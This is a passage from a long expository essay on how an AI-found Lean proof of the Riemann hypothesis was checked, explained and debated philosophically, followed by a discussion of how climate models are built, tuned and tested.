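To answer the third question, people in the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could change its meaning. Comparator and a separately written comparison program in con-leche confirmed that the code proves the statement in that file. Con-leche did the same for the four other main theorems, which include the corresponding hypothesis for a larger family of functions. Sutherland found that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal when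 each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick a member of any nonempty collection, and the third makes two objects equal when a definition groups them as equivalent.

Several checkers dealt with the fourth question. Sutherland's page gives these results for November 20:

| Program | Finished (UTC) | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, module by module | About 18:17 | All 175,187 modules |
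| nanoda | 19:05 | The exported proof, in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche | 21:19 | The exported proof, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | About 21:55 | All 175,187 modules |

Five modules reached lean4lean's step limit and passed after Sutherland raised it. When he last updated the page that evening, Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported proof, because it can use only one thread. The communities reported the next day that it had accepted the proof too. Con-leche's result is stronger evidence because of its consistency proof.

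Rubinstein repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo, starting from the files Alpöge had published, and also found no errors. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. That would be a concern if their reports were the only evidence, but Sutherland published his logs and digital fingerprints of the files, and Rubinstein published his scripts, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work. Sutherland estimates that running Comparator on the exported proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory.

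On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a more traditional attempt to prove the generalized hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

People could know that Alpöge's proof was valid without reading it. They had to read only the statement, to check that the specification matched the question, and here that was unusually easy. The statement is one line long, and its definitions were already in a widely used library. Because the statement was older than the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to fit what Claude was able to prove. Alpöge had published no written proof, so there was no second argument to compare with the code.

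## Whether a proof nobody has read gives mathematical knowledge

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in Alpöge's proof on November 21, 2026, although nobody had read it. Philosophers had been arguing about a less extreme case since 1979, when Thomas Tymoczko asked what kind of knowledge the four-color computation had given mathematicians.

His argument uses the old distinction between a priori and a posteriori knowledge. Knowledge is a priori if the reasons for it include no observations, as with the domino argument on the cut chessboard. A reader needs eyes to follow that argument on the page, but the look of the page is not one of the reasons the dominoes don't fit. Knowledge that copper conducts electricity is a posteriori because the reasons for it include experiments.

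### Tymoczko's argument

In the reconstruction by Secco and Pereira, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Traditional proofs are surveyable.
2. The four-color proof is not, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust the computer, and this trust depends on "a complex set of empirical factors", such as how reliable the machine is.
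4. So the four-color theorem is the first mathematical proposition that people know a posteriori, and the meaning of "proof" has to change.

Tymoczko thought this overturned several common beliefs about mathematics, including the belief that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science. His conclusion about certainty doesn't follow. The logician Dag Prawitz agrees with him that a theorem is known only a posteriori if its proof relies on a big computation, but adds that a computer's report of having found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

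The history of the four-color theorem supports Prawitz, since the best-known mistake was in the part that people did. Mathematicians at the time disagreed about which part to worry about. According to Appel, when Haken's son gave a talk on the proof at Berkeley in 1977, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct.

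### Four replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that a reader can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same is true if a computer produces one that nobody can follow. Someone who worries that the machine made a mistake is questioning whether it produced a proof, and that is no reason to redefine the word.

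Teller seems right about proofs, but his reply doesn't settle what people know. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a correct proof. One person believes the theorem because a friend vouched for the proof, and another because she opened the envelope and read the proof herself. Their reasons differ even though the proof is the same, so Tymoczko could give up his claim about the meaning of "proof" and keep his claim about knowledge.

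Also in 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that anything new had happened. They argued that calculation brings an empirical element into a proof whether a person or a machine does it. Someone who multiplies 89 by 97 on paper may do it twice, because people sometimes forget to carry a digit. Getting the same answer both times is evidence that it is right, and mathematicians had relied on such evidence for centuries.

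Mathematicians today also have to trust tens of thousands of pages of each other's work, as the computer scientist Paulson (2023) points out in *When is a computer proof a proof?* No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, for example, but each page of that proof had at least an author who understood it. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede stress in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof gives people reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, since in principle they can check it alone. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof had no human reader. Detlefsen and Luker therefore have a good objection to the word "first" in Tymoczko's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the Riemann case is nothing new.

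Tyler Burge argued that people can gain a priori knowledge even through a machine. A reader who reaches the last line of a long proof depends on memory for the earlier lines, but nobody adds "my memory is reliable" as a premise. Memory preserves the reasons for the conclusion but is not one of them. Burge thinks learning from other people is similar. People are entitled to accept a claim that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have a reason to doubt it. In 1998 he extended this view to computers.

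The view fits a pocket calculator well but the Riemann proof less well, because Lean's kernel bug in July had given people a reason for doubt. They addressed it by running several checkers on different machines. Burge could reply that evidence that removes a doubt does not become part of the reason for the belief. He may be right, but then describing the knowledge as a priori leaves out most of what people had to do to get it.

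In 2007 Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord made use of the difference between searching for a proof and checking it. The search may need a great deal of complicated software, but people only have to trust one small checker. They concluded that people can know a theorem a priori from a proof like Gonthier's. Their case needs two premises:

- If the checker runs correctly and accepts a file, the theorem in the file is true.
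- The checker ran correctly and accepted this file.

People can establish the first premise by reasoning, and the consistency proof for con-leche does much of this for Lean. They can know the second only by looking at what a machine did, so Tymoczko was right on this point. But a reader of an ordinary proof also relies on a premise of this kind, that their attention never lapsed, and attention lapses far more often than processors fail.

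The observations involved are also quite unlike the evidence for a scientific law. Paulson points out that extensive calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. The formula n² + n + 41 shows why many confirming cases aren't enough, since it gives primes for the forty values from n = 0 to n = 39 and fails at n = 40. A Lean check is evidence that a proof exists, not a sample of cases, and if the proof exists, the theorem has no exceptions.

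*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes earlier technological changes as moving the standards of proof toward those of natural science, which accepts experiments that are properly designed, run and reported. That is a good standard for the run of a checker, which is why Sutherland's published logs matter. By November 21 people knew, in any ordinary sense of "know", that the Riemann hypothesis was true, even though some of their reasons came from observing computers.

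### Knowing that, knowing why and using the method

In a 1994 essay, William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote that the controversy over the four-color proof arose mostly because people wanted to understand a proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about correctness. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, quotes the same essay for the view that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and have no quota of theorems to meet.

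A computer's list of failed arrangements would show only that the chessboard puzzle has no solution, while the coloring argument also shows why.

Someone who has understood the coloring argument can use the idea on other problems. For example, it shows that 25 straight tiles, each four squares long, can't cover a ten-by-ten board, even though their total area matches. If the board is colored in diagonal stripes, with four colors repeating in the same order, every tile covers one square of each color. The tiles would therefore need 25 squares of each color, but the board has 25, 26, 25 and 24. The computer's list of failed domino arrangements would not help solve this problem.

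A proof that works through a long list of cases often shows that a theorem is true without explaining why. Secco and Pereira cite E. R. Swart, who argued in 1980 that if the four-color proof doesn't explain its theorem, then no proof by exhaustion explains anything. He was right that the problem comes from the cases and can arise in proofs done by hand. Still, parts of the four-color proof do explain something. Some vertex must end with positive charge because the total charge is 12, but nobody has a comparable reason why every configuration on the list is reducible. Graph theorists have used discharging on many other problems, so a method can be useful elsewhere even when people don't fully understand why the original theorem is true.

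### Proof as a social process

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians discuss the proof, simplify it, teach it and use the theorem in their own work, and in doing so they find mistakes. The three were attacking the idea of formally proving programs correct. They expected such proofs to be so long and dull that nobody would read them, so the proofs could not go through this process.

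They were right that many proofs would go unread. Tao reports that collections of open problems already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. But readers don't reliably find errors. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem for a decade.

A recent example is Masullo's draft on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which an expert had been reading for months. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes how about ninety people and their AI coding agents then translated it into Lean. Within ten days of the draft's release, they had found 293 statements that were false as printed and shown that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. This formalization was also a social process, although De Millo and his colleagues had treated formal proof as a rival to such processes.

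The social process also spreads understanding. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years giving talks and simplifying the argument until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies will now produce "true/false" statements faster than anyone can do this work.

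Tao's essay uses Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to explain the danger. Solving problems, training students and developing theories used to go together, so mathematicians could reward solutions and expect the rest to follow. They can no longer expect this if a company builds a system to produce as many solutions as possible.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further and say that an answer without an intelligible proof doesn't solve a problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, share and use. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without understanding some of the ideas behind it. They compare OpenAI's answer to the Navier–Stokes problem with 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything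 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, though they admit that OpenAI supplied much more than an answer.

They think an understandable argument that doesn't prove its result is at least as bad. Their example is one of Thurston's own theorems, about three-dimensional shapes. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that a great insight with incomplete proofs could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" to others.

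De Toffoli and Duede grant that a Lean proof makes a result certain. If it does, people who have checked the proof know the theorem, whether or not we call the proof a solution. That knowledge can be useful without an explanation. In 1976 Gary Miller found a test for prime numbers that is both fast and certain if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later showed that, for a number n, repeating the test with every base up to 2(ln n)² is enough, which means about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. Alpöge's theorems cover the case required for Miller's test, so the test no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis, and people can use it without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

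An unexplained verdict about values would be harder to use. Suppose the resident who opposes the new clinic learns from a computation only that she would drop her objection after idealized reflection. She may have good evidence for this, but she doesn't know which of her reasons was mistaken, so she can't judge the change for herself.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that ideas of understanding and valid proof have changed before, for example when symbolic calculation followed geometric construction. He adds that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but this last prediction proved fairly accurate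 two months later.

### How people shortened and explained the Riemann proof

Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof, but called the 250,000 pages that resulted an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Buzzard said that people didn't even know why the theorem was true.

A community project first tried to shorten the Lean code by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this would have removed at most about 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Code can be longer than necessary even when a proof uses all of it. If a proof establishes the same fact separately in fifty cases and needs every case, deleting unused code removes none of the fifty passages. One general lemma might replace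 them all, but somebody has to find it and rewrite the proof around it.

The project also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, and many of these belong to established theories that Mathlib didn't yet contain. The 17 million lines therefore contain less new mathematics than their number suggests.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000 lines with notes for human readers. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the rewrite takes an hour or two on an ordinary one with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. On November 26, Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems and that all six kernels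 he ran accept it.

The rewrite lets many more people check for themselves that the theorem is true, but it helps less with understanding. The edition meant for readers is four times as long as the compact one, so a proof's length is a poor measure of how hard it is to follow.

Several people were already writing explanations. Rubinstein posted 164 pages on November 21 and expanded them to 265 the next day, and later added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust. Both had AI models do much of the drafting. Bartosz Naskręcki made an illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into three stages:

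- Arithmetic puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. There are stretches of numbers as far out as one likes, each running from some Y to Y^(3/2), on which the sum up to x is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε). Here ε can be any small positive number.
- Analysis shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would conflict with this limit.
- A symmetry of the zeta function pairs any zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right, apart from −2, −4 and so on. Since there are none on the right, the remaining zeros must all have real part exactly 1/2.

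A zero with real part 0.6 illustrates the second stage. It would add a wave to the sum whose height grows like a constant times x^0.6. If ε is 0.001, the limit grows only like x^0.509. At x = 10²⁰ these powers are 10¹² and about 1.5 × 10¹⁰, and the gap keeps widening, so the wave eventually exceeds the limit whatever the constant is. The full argument also has to show that other waves don't hide this one on the stretches where the limit holds.

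The analysis and the symmetry are well understood, and two kernels have separately checked that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the limit on the sums is correct. Mathematicians can therefore identify the gap in their understanding quite precisely. They don't yet know why the limit holds. The argument for the limit uses long chains of constructions from several areas of number theory, and Rubinstein's 265 pages reduce it to thirteen hypotheses, which they leave unproved. In Bassler's terms, global surveyability has come before local surveyability, because people can see why the steps would be enough but can't use these guides to check every step.

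Three months before the Riemann proof, Tao wrote an essay that sorts results into stages by how far mathematicians have digested them. The Riemann proof passed quickly through the first two stages.

| Stage | What happens | The Riemann proof by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | Released on November 20 |
| Verification | People confirm that it is correct | Certified on November 21 |
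| Exposition | Someone explains it clearly | Several guides, with gaps |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians digest it and build on it | Talks and a first extension |
| Canonicalization | The result enters textbooks with its "right proof rather than its first proof" | Still to come |

Authors and their tools can't complete the later stages alone, because acceptance depends on other people. Tao says mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to publish, but it isn't a reason to doubt the theorem.

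Tao also warns that AI-written explanations can be too smooth. When people write proofs, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows the reader where the difficulty lies, but polished AI prose may make every step look equally easy. The lists of unproved steps in Rubinstein's and Adriazola's guides restore some of that information.

Many mathematicians are interested in this work. On December 1, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater for the talk on which Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* is based. Explaining a proof has usually earned less credit than finding one, and Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received.

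McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields, which are number systems that enlarge the fractions. The extension still depends on three published theorems. De Toffoli and Duede expect mathematicians to make further progress by using the ideas in an intelligible proof. If Axiom's AI system did most of the work on the extension, as it did for the finite simple groups, then the method was useful elsewhere before people could fully explain why it worked the first time.

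## How climate models are built and why they cannot be proved correct

A climate model is a program that calculates how air, water, ice and land would behave over years or centuries. The scientists who write it know from the start that parts of it are only roughly right. Nobody can check it the way they can check the Riemann proof, by reading a one-line statement and leaving the rest to a program, because nothing in mathematics defines what the model's output should be.

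### From equations to a simulated climate

A climate model starts from conservation laws. If more air flows into a region than out of it, the mass of air inside must rise by the difference. Conservation of energy and momentum similarly gives equations for temperatures, winds and ocean currents.

The equations apply at every point and every instant, which is more than a computer can handle. Modelers therefore divide the atmosphere and ocean into cells, give each cell a single value for temperature, humidity and so on, and advance the simulation in short time steps. At each step, the program calculates what flows between neighboring cells. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual grid spacing as 25 to 300 kilometers.

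A cloud can be far smaller than a cell, so the program needs a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the effect of all the clouds in a cell from the cell's own values, such as its average humidity. But cells with the same average humidity can have different cloud cover. If half of a cell has a relative humidity of 60 percent and the other half 100 percent, clouds can form in the second half. A cell with 80 percent throughout has the same average and no clouds, yet a formula that uses only the average gives the same estimate for both. Modelers also need parameterizations for turbulence, falling rain and much else.

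In a climate model, separate programs simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, and another program passes heat, water and momentum between them. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), which scientists develop mainly at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, has about 1.5 million lines of code. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) uses a version with 48,602 grid points around the globe and 30 levels in the atmosphere, or about 1.46 million cells.

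Modelers then run the program many times from slightly different starting states. Baker and colleagues changed the starting air temperatures only around the fourteenth decimal place, and within hours the differences were as large as the errors in weather forecasters' estimates of the current atmosphere. A run therefore can't predict the weather on a particular day decades ahead, but averages over many days are much steadier. Hourdin and colleagues estimate that the starting state typically changes the simulated warming over a century by about 0.1°C either way.

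### A climate model in one line

A much smaller calculation shows what all this machinery is for. Averaged over the globe, sunlight delivers about 340 watts per square meter, and Earth absorbs about 240 of them. To keep a steady temperature, it must radiate 240 back to space. A perfect radiator at temperature T, in degrees above absolute zero, emits σT⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting this equal to 240 gives

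T = (240/σ)^(1/4) ≈ 255,

or about −18°C. The surface actually averages about 15°C, because greenhouse gases and clouds absorb much of the heat that leaves it, and most of the radiation that reaches space comes from colder air higher up.

Another one-line formula, which Hourdin and colleagues use, estimates warming:

ΔT ≈ F/(κ − λ).

F is the forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add, in watts per square meter. For each degree of warming, the deep ocean takes up κ watts and the planet loses another −λ watts to space (λ is negative). In 2003 the forcing was about 1.7, and the models' average for κ − λ is about 2, so the formula gives 1.7/2 = 0.85°C. The observed warming since the industrial era began was about one degree.

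The values of λ and κ have to come from outside the formula. The value of λ depends on how clouds, water vapor and ice respond to warming, and it ranges from −0.6 to −1.8 across models, while κ ranges from about 0.5 to 1.2. Combining the extremes gives a warming of 0.6 to 1.5 degrees for the same forcing. A full model has to calculate these responses from the behavior of its cells, and it also shows how the warming differs between regions and seasons.

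### Why a proof is out of reach

Proving a climate model correct would first require a specification of what counts as correct. One candidate is that the output must stay within a stated distance of the true solution of the equations. The cooling cup of coffee had an exact solution to compare with, but nobody has one for the whole atmosphere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, a program that cuts continuous equations into steps can at best approximate their solution. Because tiny differences soon change the weather completely, no useful limit on the error in a given day's weather could hold for long.

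Parameterizations are even harder to specify. A proof could establish that the program computes a cloud formula exactly as written, but not that real clouds follow the formula.

*Assessing climate model software quality* (Pipitone and Easterbrook, 2012) describes two further difficulties. Testers often have no correct answers to check results against, which software researchers call the oracle problem. The tolerance problem is that modelers knowingly accept some error, such as that from rounding or a coarse grid, which can make a mistake hard to detect. If modelers expect Arctic temperatures to be wrong by up to two degrees, they won't notice a bug that adds half a degree.

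Some pieces of a climate model can still be proved correct. If the program subtracts from one cell exactly what it adds to the next, the total can't change, and a proof assistant could confirm this (ignoring rounding). In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) deny that anyone can verify a whole model of nature, but accept that its purely mathematical components may be verifiable.

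### How modelers check the code

Most code verification consists of tests. For example, modelers add up the mass and energy in the model to see whether any has been lost. This catches many mistakes, but not one that sends the right amount of heat to the wrong place. Exact conservation of energy is also difficult in practice, according to Hourdin and colleagues.

A stricter test is bit-for-bit reproduction, in which two runs must agree to the last binary digit. CESM should pass it whenever the version, settings, machine and number of processors are the same. If a programmer tidies code without meaning to change the calculation, a single different digit shows that something changed. Steve Easterbrook, who studies how climate scientists write software, also lists broader tests, such as whether the model's climate stays realistic and stable when the influences on it are steady.

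Bit-for-bit tests stop working when modelers move to another machine or compiler, because the new one may add numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. Both programs are correct, but in a climate model such a difference soon produces different weather.

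The CESM group used to deal with this by running the model for about 400 simulated years on the new machine and asking a senior climate scientist to approve the results. Baker and colleagues replaced that judgment with a statistical test. They ran the accepted version 151 times for one year each, with tiny changes in the starting temperatures, and recorded the yearly global averages of 120 quantities. Many of these rise and fall together, so the group converted them into uncorrelated combinations, called principal components, and used the first 50. A user then runs the new setup three times. A component fails in a run if its value lies more than two standard deviations from the average of the 151 runs, and the new setup fails if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

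A sound setup will rarely fail by chance. Each component has about a 5 percent chance of failing any one run, so it has about a 0.7 percent chance of failing at least two of the three runs. With 50 independent components, the chance that three or more of them fail at least two runs is about 0.6 percent. Baker and colleagues chose the rule by simulation and put its false alarm rate at 0.5 percent.

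| Change to CESM | Setups tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or settings that should not affect the climate | 5 | 5 |
| Physical parameters that should affect it | 11 | 1 |
| Other machines that CESM supports | 9 | 6 |
| More aggressive optimization by the compiler | 3 | 2 |

Lowering one of the altered parameters, the minimum humidity for low clouds, from 89.75 to 85 percent made 44 components fail. The change that passed affects how strongly the model smooths out small-scale motion. It probably alters extremes, such as heavy rainfall, without changing the yearly global averages. That is a serious gap, since people often want to know about extremes. The three machines that failed did so narrowly, and repeat tests on two of them gave mixed results.

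The method has found bugs. An early version of the test exposed an error in the cloud-generation code that occurred only on a machine that stores the bytes of each number in the opposite order from the others. Later, a new sea-ice program that was not supposed to change the simulated climate failed the test on every machine, and the developers found several errors in it. *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model* notes that locating the cause of a failure in millions of lines of code is a separate, difficult task. In *The ensemble consistency test* (2025), Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues extend the method to another model, MPAS.

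But the test compares a new setup only with one scientists have already accepted. If the accepted version contains a mistake, all 151 runs contain it too, and a model with the mistake corrected might fail the test.

### Counting the bugs

To measure the code's quality more generally, Pipitone and Easterbrook counted the problems that developers had fixed per thousand lines of code in two full climate models and an ocean model, all unnamed. They compared these counts with those for well-known open-source software, including the Apache web server and VTK, a package for drawing scientific images. They counted formal bug reports and searched the developers' notes on each change for words such as "bug" and "fix".

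One of their methods counts the problems within six months of a version's release. The medians per thousand lines were as follows:

| Software | Fixes found in developers' notes | Fixed bug reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean model | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Climate model | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Climate model | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Apache | 3.59 | 0.76 |
| VTK | 1.22 | 0.01 |

Pipitone and Easterbrook conclude that the climate software is at least as good as the other projects. The developers' notes support this, though only barely in the comparison with VTK, and VTK did better than all three models by the count of bug reports. The researchers' search of the notes was also rough. For example, it counted a note about removing two unused variables as a fix.

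A low bug count is hard to interpret, because developers can fix only the bugs they find. Shape of Code's *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (2012) argues that the easiest way to get a low count is not to look very hard. Pipitone and Easterbrook themselves say that untested or abandoned software could score well. They suggest that climate modelers may be unusually careful, or may ignore bugs that don't affect the science. It is also possible that serious bugs crash the model, so developers fix them before anyone reports them, while the other bugs barely affect the simulated climate. In a blog post about Pipitone's thesis, which reports similarly low counts, Easterbrook wrote that the result "may well be meaningless", because standard measures of software quality don't suit large simulations.

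Comparing separately written programs is more revealing. Pipitone and Easterbrook describe a 1997 study in which Les Hatton gave the same data to nine programs meant to process seismic measurements in the same way. Their results agreed to only one significant digit. These were not climate models, but the study is a reason not to assume that scientific software is sound just because experts wrote it. *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* argues more broadly that much of the difficulty of trusting simulations comes from modelers' failure to adopt sound software engineering.

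### Tuning

Even perfect code needs values for the parameters in its formulas, and observations often allow a wide range. Modelers tune the model by choosing values within that range that bring its output closer to selected observations. Hourdin and colleagues report that 22 of the 23 modeling centers in a 2014 survey said they tuned their models.

When modelers tune a climate model, their most important target is the energy balance. An error of one watt per square meter typically shifts the model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square meter, give or take several watts, so an untuned model could easily settle a few degrees away from the real climate. Modelers may, for example, change the speed at which ice crystals fall. Faster crystals leave fewer ice clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. The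 modelers look for a speed that brings both flows close to 240 watts per square meter.

A tuned model might match the data whether or not it is right. Two hypothetical models show how this could happen with past warming. Both have the same forcing from greenhouse gases. Aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, have offset more of that forcing in one model than in the other.

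| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing so far | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| κ − λ | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Warming so far | 0.87°C | 0.87°C |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing reaches 6 and aerosols are gone | 4.0°C | 2.6°C |

The past record gives no basis for choosing between the two models, although their projections differ by 1.4 degrees. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found a similar pattern in real models. Those that warmed more for a given forcing tended to have a smaller forcing. Hourdin and colleagues say this could mean that some groups had tuned their models to match past warming, perhaps without intending to, but they note that there are other explanations and that the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

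The climate scientist Judith Curry, a critic of how modelers handle uncertainty, complains in *The art and science of climate model tuning* (2016) that modeling groups have documented their tuning poorly. In *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny* (2016), she quotes modelers who concede much of this criticism. They say that a model that failed to reproduce twentieth-century warming would probably never be published, so reproducing that warming is no longer a useful measure of a model's quality.

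Modelers disagree about whether to use that warming at all. In the survey, 35 percent rated it very important or decisive in developing their models, and 30 percent would not consider it. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate agree that modeling groups should be clearer about what they do, but say that most don't tune precisely to the trend. For example, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton warmed too little over the twentieth century. Tests after the model was finished showed that its developers could have fixed this by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but observations don't support such a small size. The version they had submitted for international comparison warmed too little.

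Hourdin and colleagues regard tuning as unavoidable, but stress that it can't make a model match everything. Many models produce a second band of tropical rain in the Pacific that doesn't exist in reality, and tuning has not removed it. Improving one result often makes another worse. Hourdin and colleagues want modelling groups to publish their tuning targets, and to take models that match recent warming and test them on other climates, such as that of the last ice age.

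These replies seem adequate for the energy balance. A model adjusted to match that one global total can still get the seasons, winds and rainfall patterns wrong, so getting those right counts for something. The replies are weaker for past warming when a group has used it as a target, because agreement with data counts for little once people have adjusted the model to fit them. The same would hold for a computed value. Someone who adjusted a description of idealized reflection until it condemned slavery couldn't cite that verdict as evidence that the description was right.

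### Open systems

Oreskes and colleagues argue that no amount of testing could verify a model of nature. They use "verify" to mean "show to be true", and they think this is possible only in a closed system, where the symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside can interfere. In their example, someone sincerely promises to stay home and work if it rains, but is out when it rains because of a death in the family. The promise left out a circumstance that nobody had thought to mention. A model of groundwater or climate also always leaves things out, because its makers never have complete measurements or a complete list of the processes that matter.

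When such a model disagrees with observations, its makers know that something is wrong but often don't know what. Agreement can be harder to interpret, because different models can give the same output, as Models A and B do for past warming, and two errors can cancel unnoticed. Oreskes and colleagues also object to a common procedure in hydrology, in which modelers adjust a model to fit half of their data and then "verify" it on the other half. The second fit is usually poor, so they adjust the model again, which Oreskes and colleagues say makes the second half part of the tuning rather than a test of the model.

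They conclude that observations can confirm a model only partly and by degrees. This is right, but as they acknowledge, it applies to all knowledge of nature. Nobody has verified, in their sense, that copper conducts electricity. Their argument is a good reason not to call a climate model "verified" without saying what the tests were. But partial confirmation can be strong enough to act on, so the argument doesn't support their other conclusion, that models are mainly useful for guiding further research.

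### Whether code verification and validation can be separated

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that the two steps in testing a model are not so separate in practice. In principle, modelers first check that the program solves its equations and then check the equations against the world. But they choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes adjust the equations to cancel errors in the method of solving them.

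The cup of coffee shows how this can happen. Suppose a thermometer reads 22.1 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes, while the program with one-minute steps gives 20.9. A modeler who doesn't know that the true cooling rate is 0.1 per minute could match the measurement by setting the program's rate to 0.095. The program now gives 22.1, but only because the wrong rate makes up for the coarse steps. If a colleague then improves the program by halving the steps, the answer moves away from the measurement, to 22.7. Hourdin and colleagues report that in climate models, too, a better formula often makes the results worse until someone retunes the rest.

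Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, connect the dispute with a problem that the physicist Pierre Duhem raised: an experiment tests many assumptions together, so a failure doesn't show which one is wrong. Separating code verification from validation is supposed to prevent this. Beisbart, in *On Right Solutions and Right Equations*, defends the separation for climate simulations and argues that verification comes first. He has a good case in the coffee example, since halving the steps before looking at the thermometer would show that the program was not solving its equation accurately.

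That remedy is harder to apply to a climate model. Modelers can make the cells smaller, but a cloud formula tuned for cells 100 kilometers wide may not suit cells half that size, so they often have to change the equations along with the grid. Winsberg therefore seems right about the model as a whole. Modelers can still test some parts of the code separately. If a program loses mass where its equations conserve it, it has a bug, even if its output matches measured temperatures.

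## Testing climate models against what happened

How strongly a match with observations supports a climate model depends on what the modelers already knew. The match is weak evidence if they tuned the model to the same data.

An out-of-sample test uses data that were not used to build or adjust the model, so the model has a real chance of failing. Climates of the distant past can provide such data. Forecasts published before the event are a better test, because nobody can fit a model to measurements that don't exist yet.

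### An ice age as a test

About 20,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, Earth was roughly 5 to 7°C colder than in the nineteenth century. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran version 2 of CESM, the model from Colorado, with the ice sheets and low carbon dioxide of that time. The simulated planet cooled by more than 11°C. They later traced much of the excess cooling to the model's clouds. The program set an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles and calculated the clouds in time steps that were too long. With both problems corrected, the model eventually warms by about 4°C when carbon dioxide doubles, down from more than 5°C.

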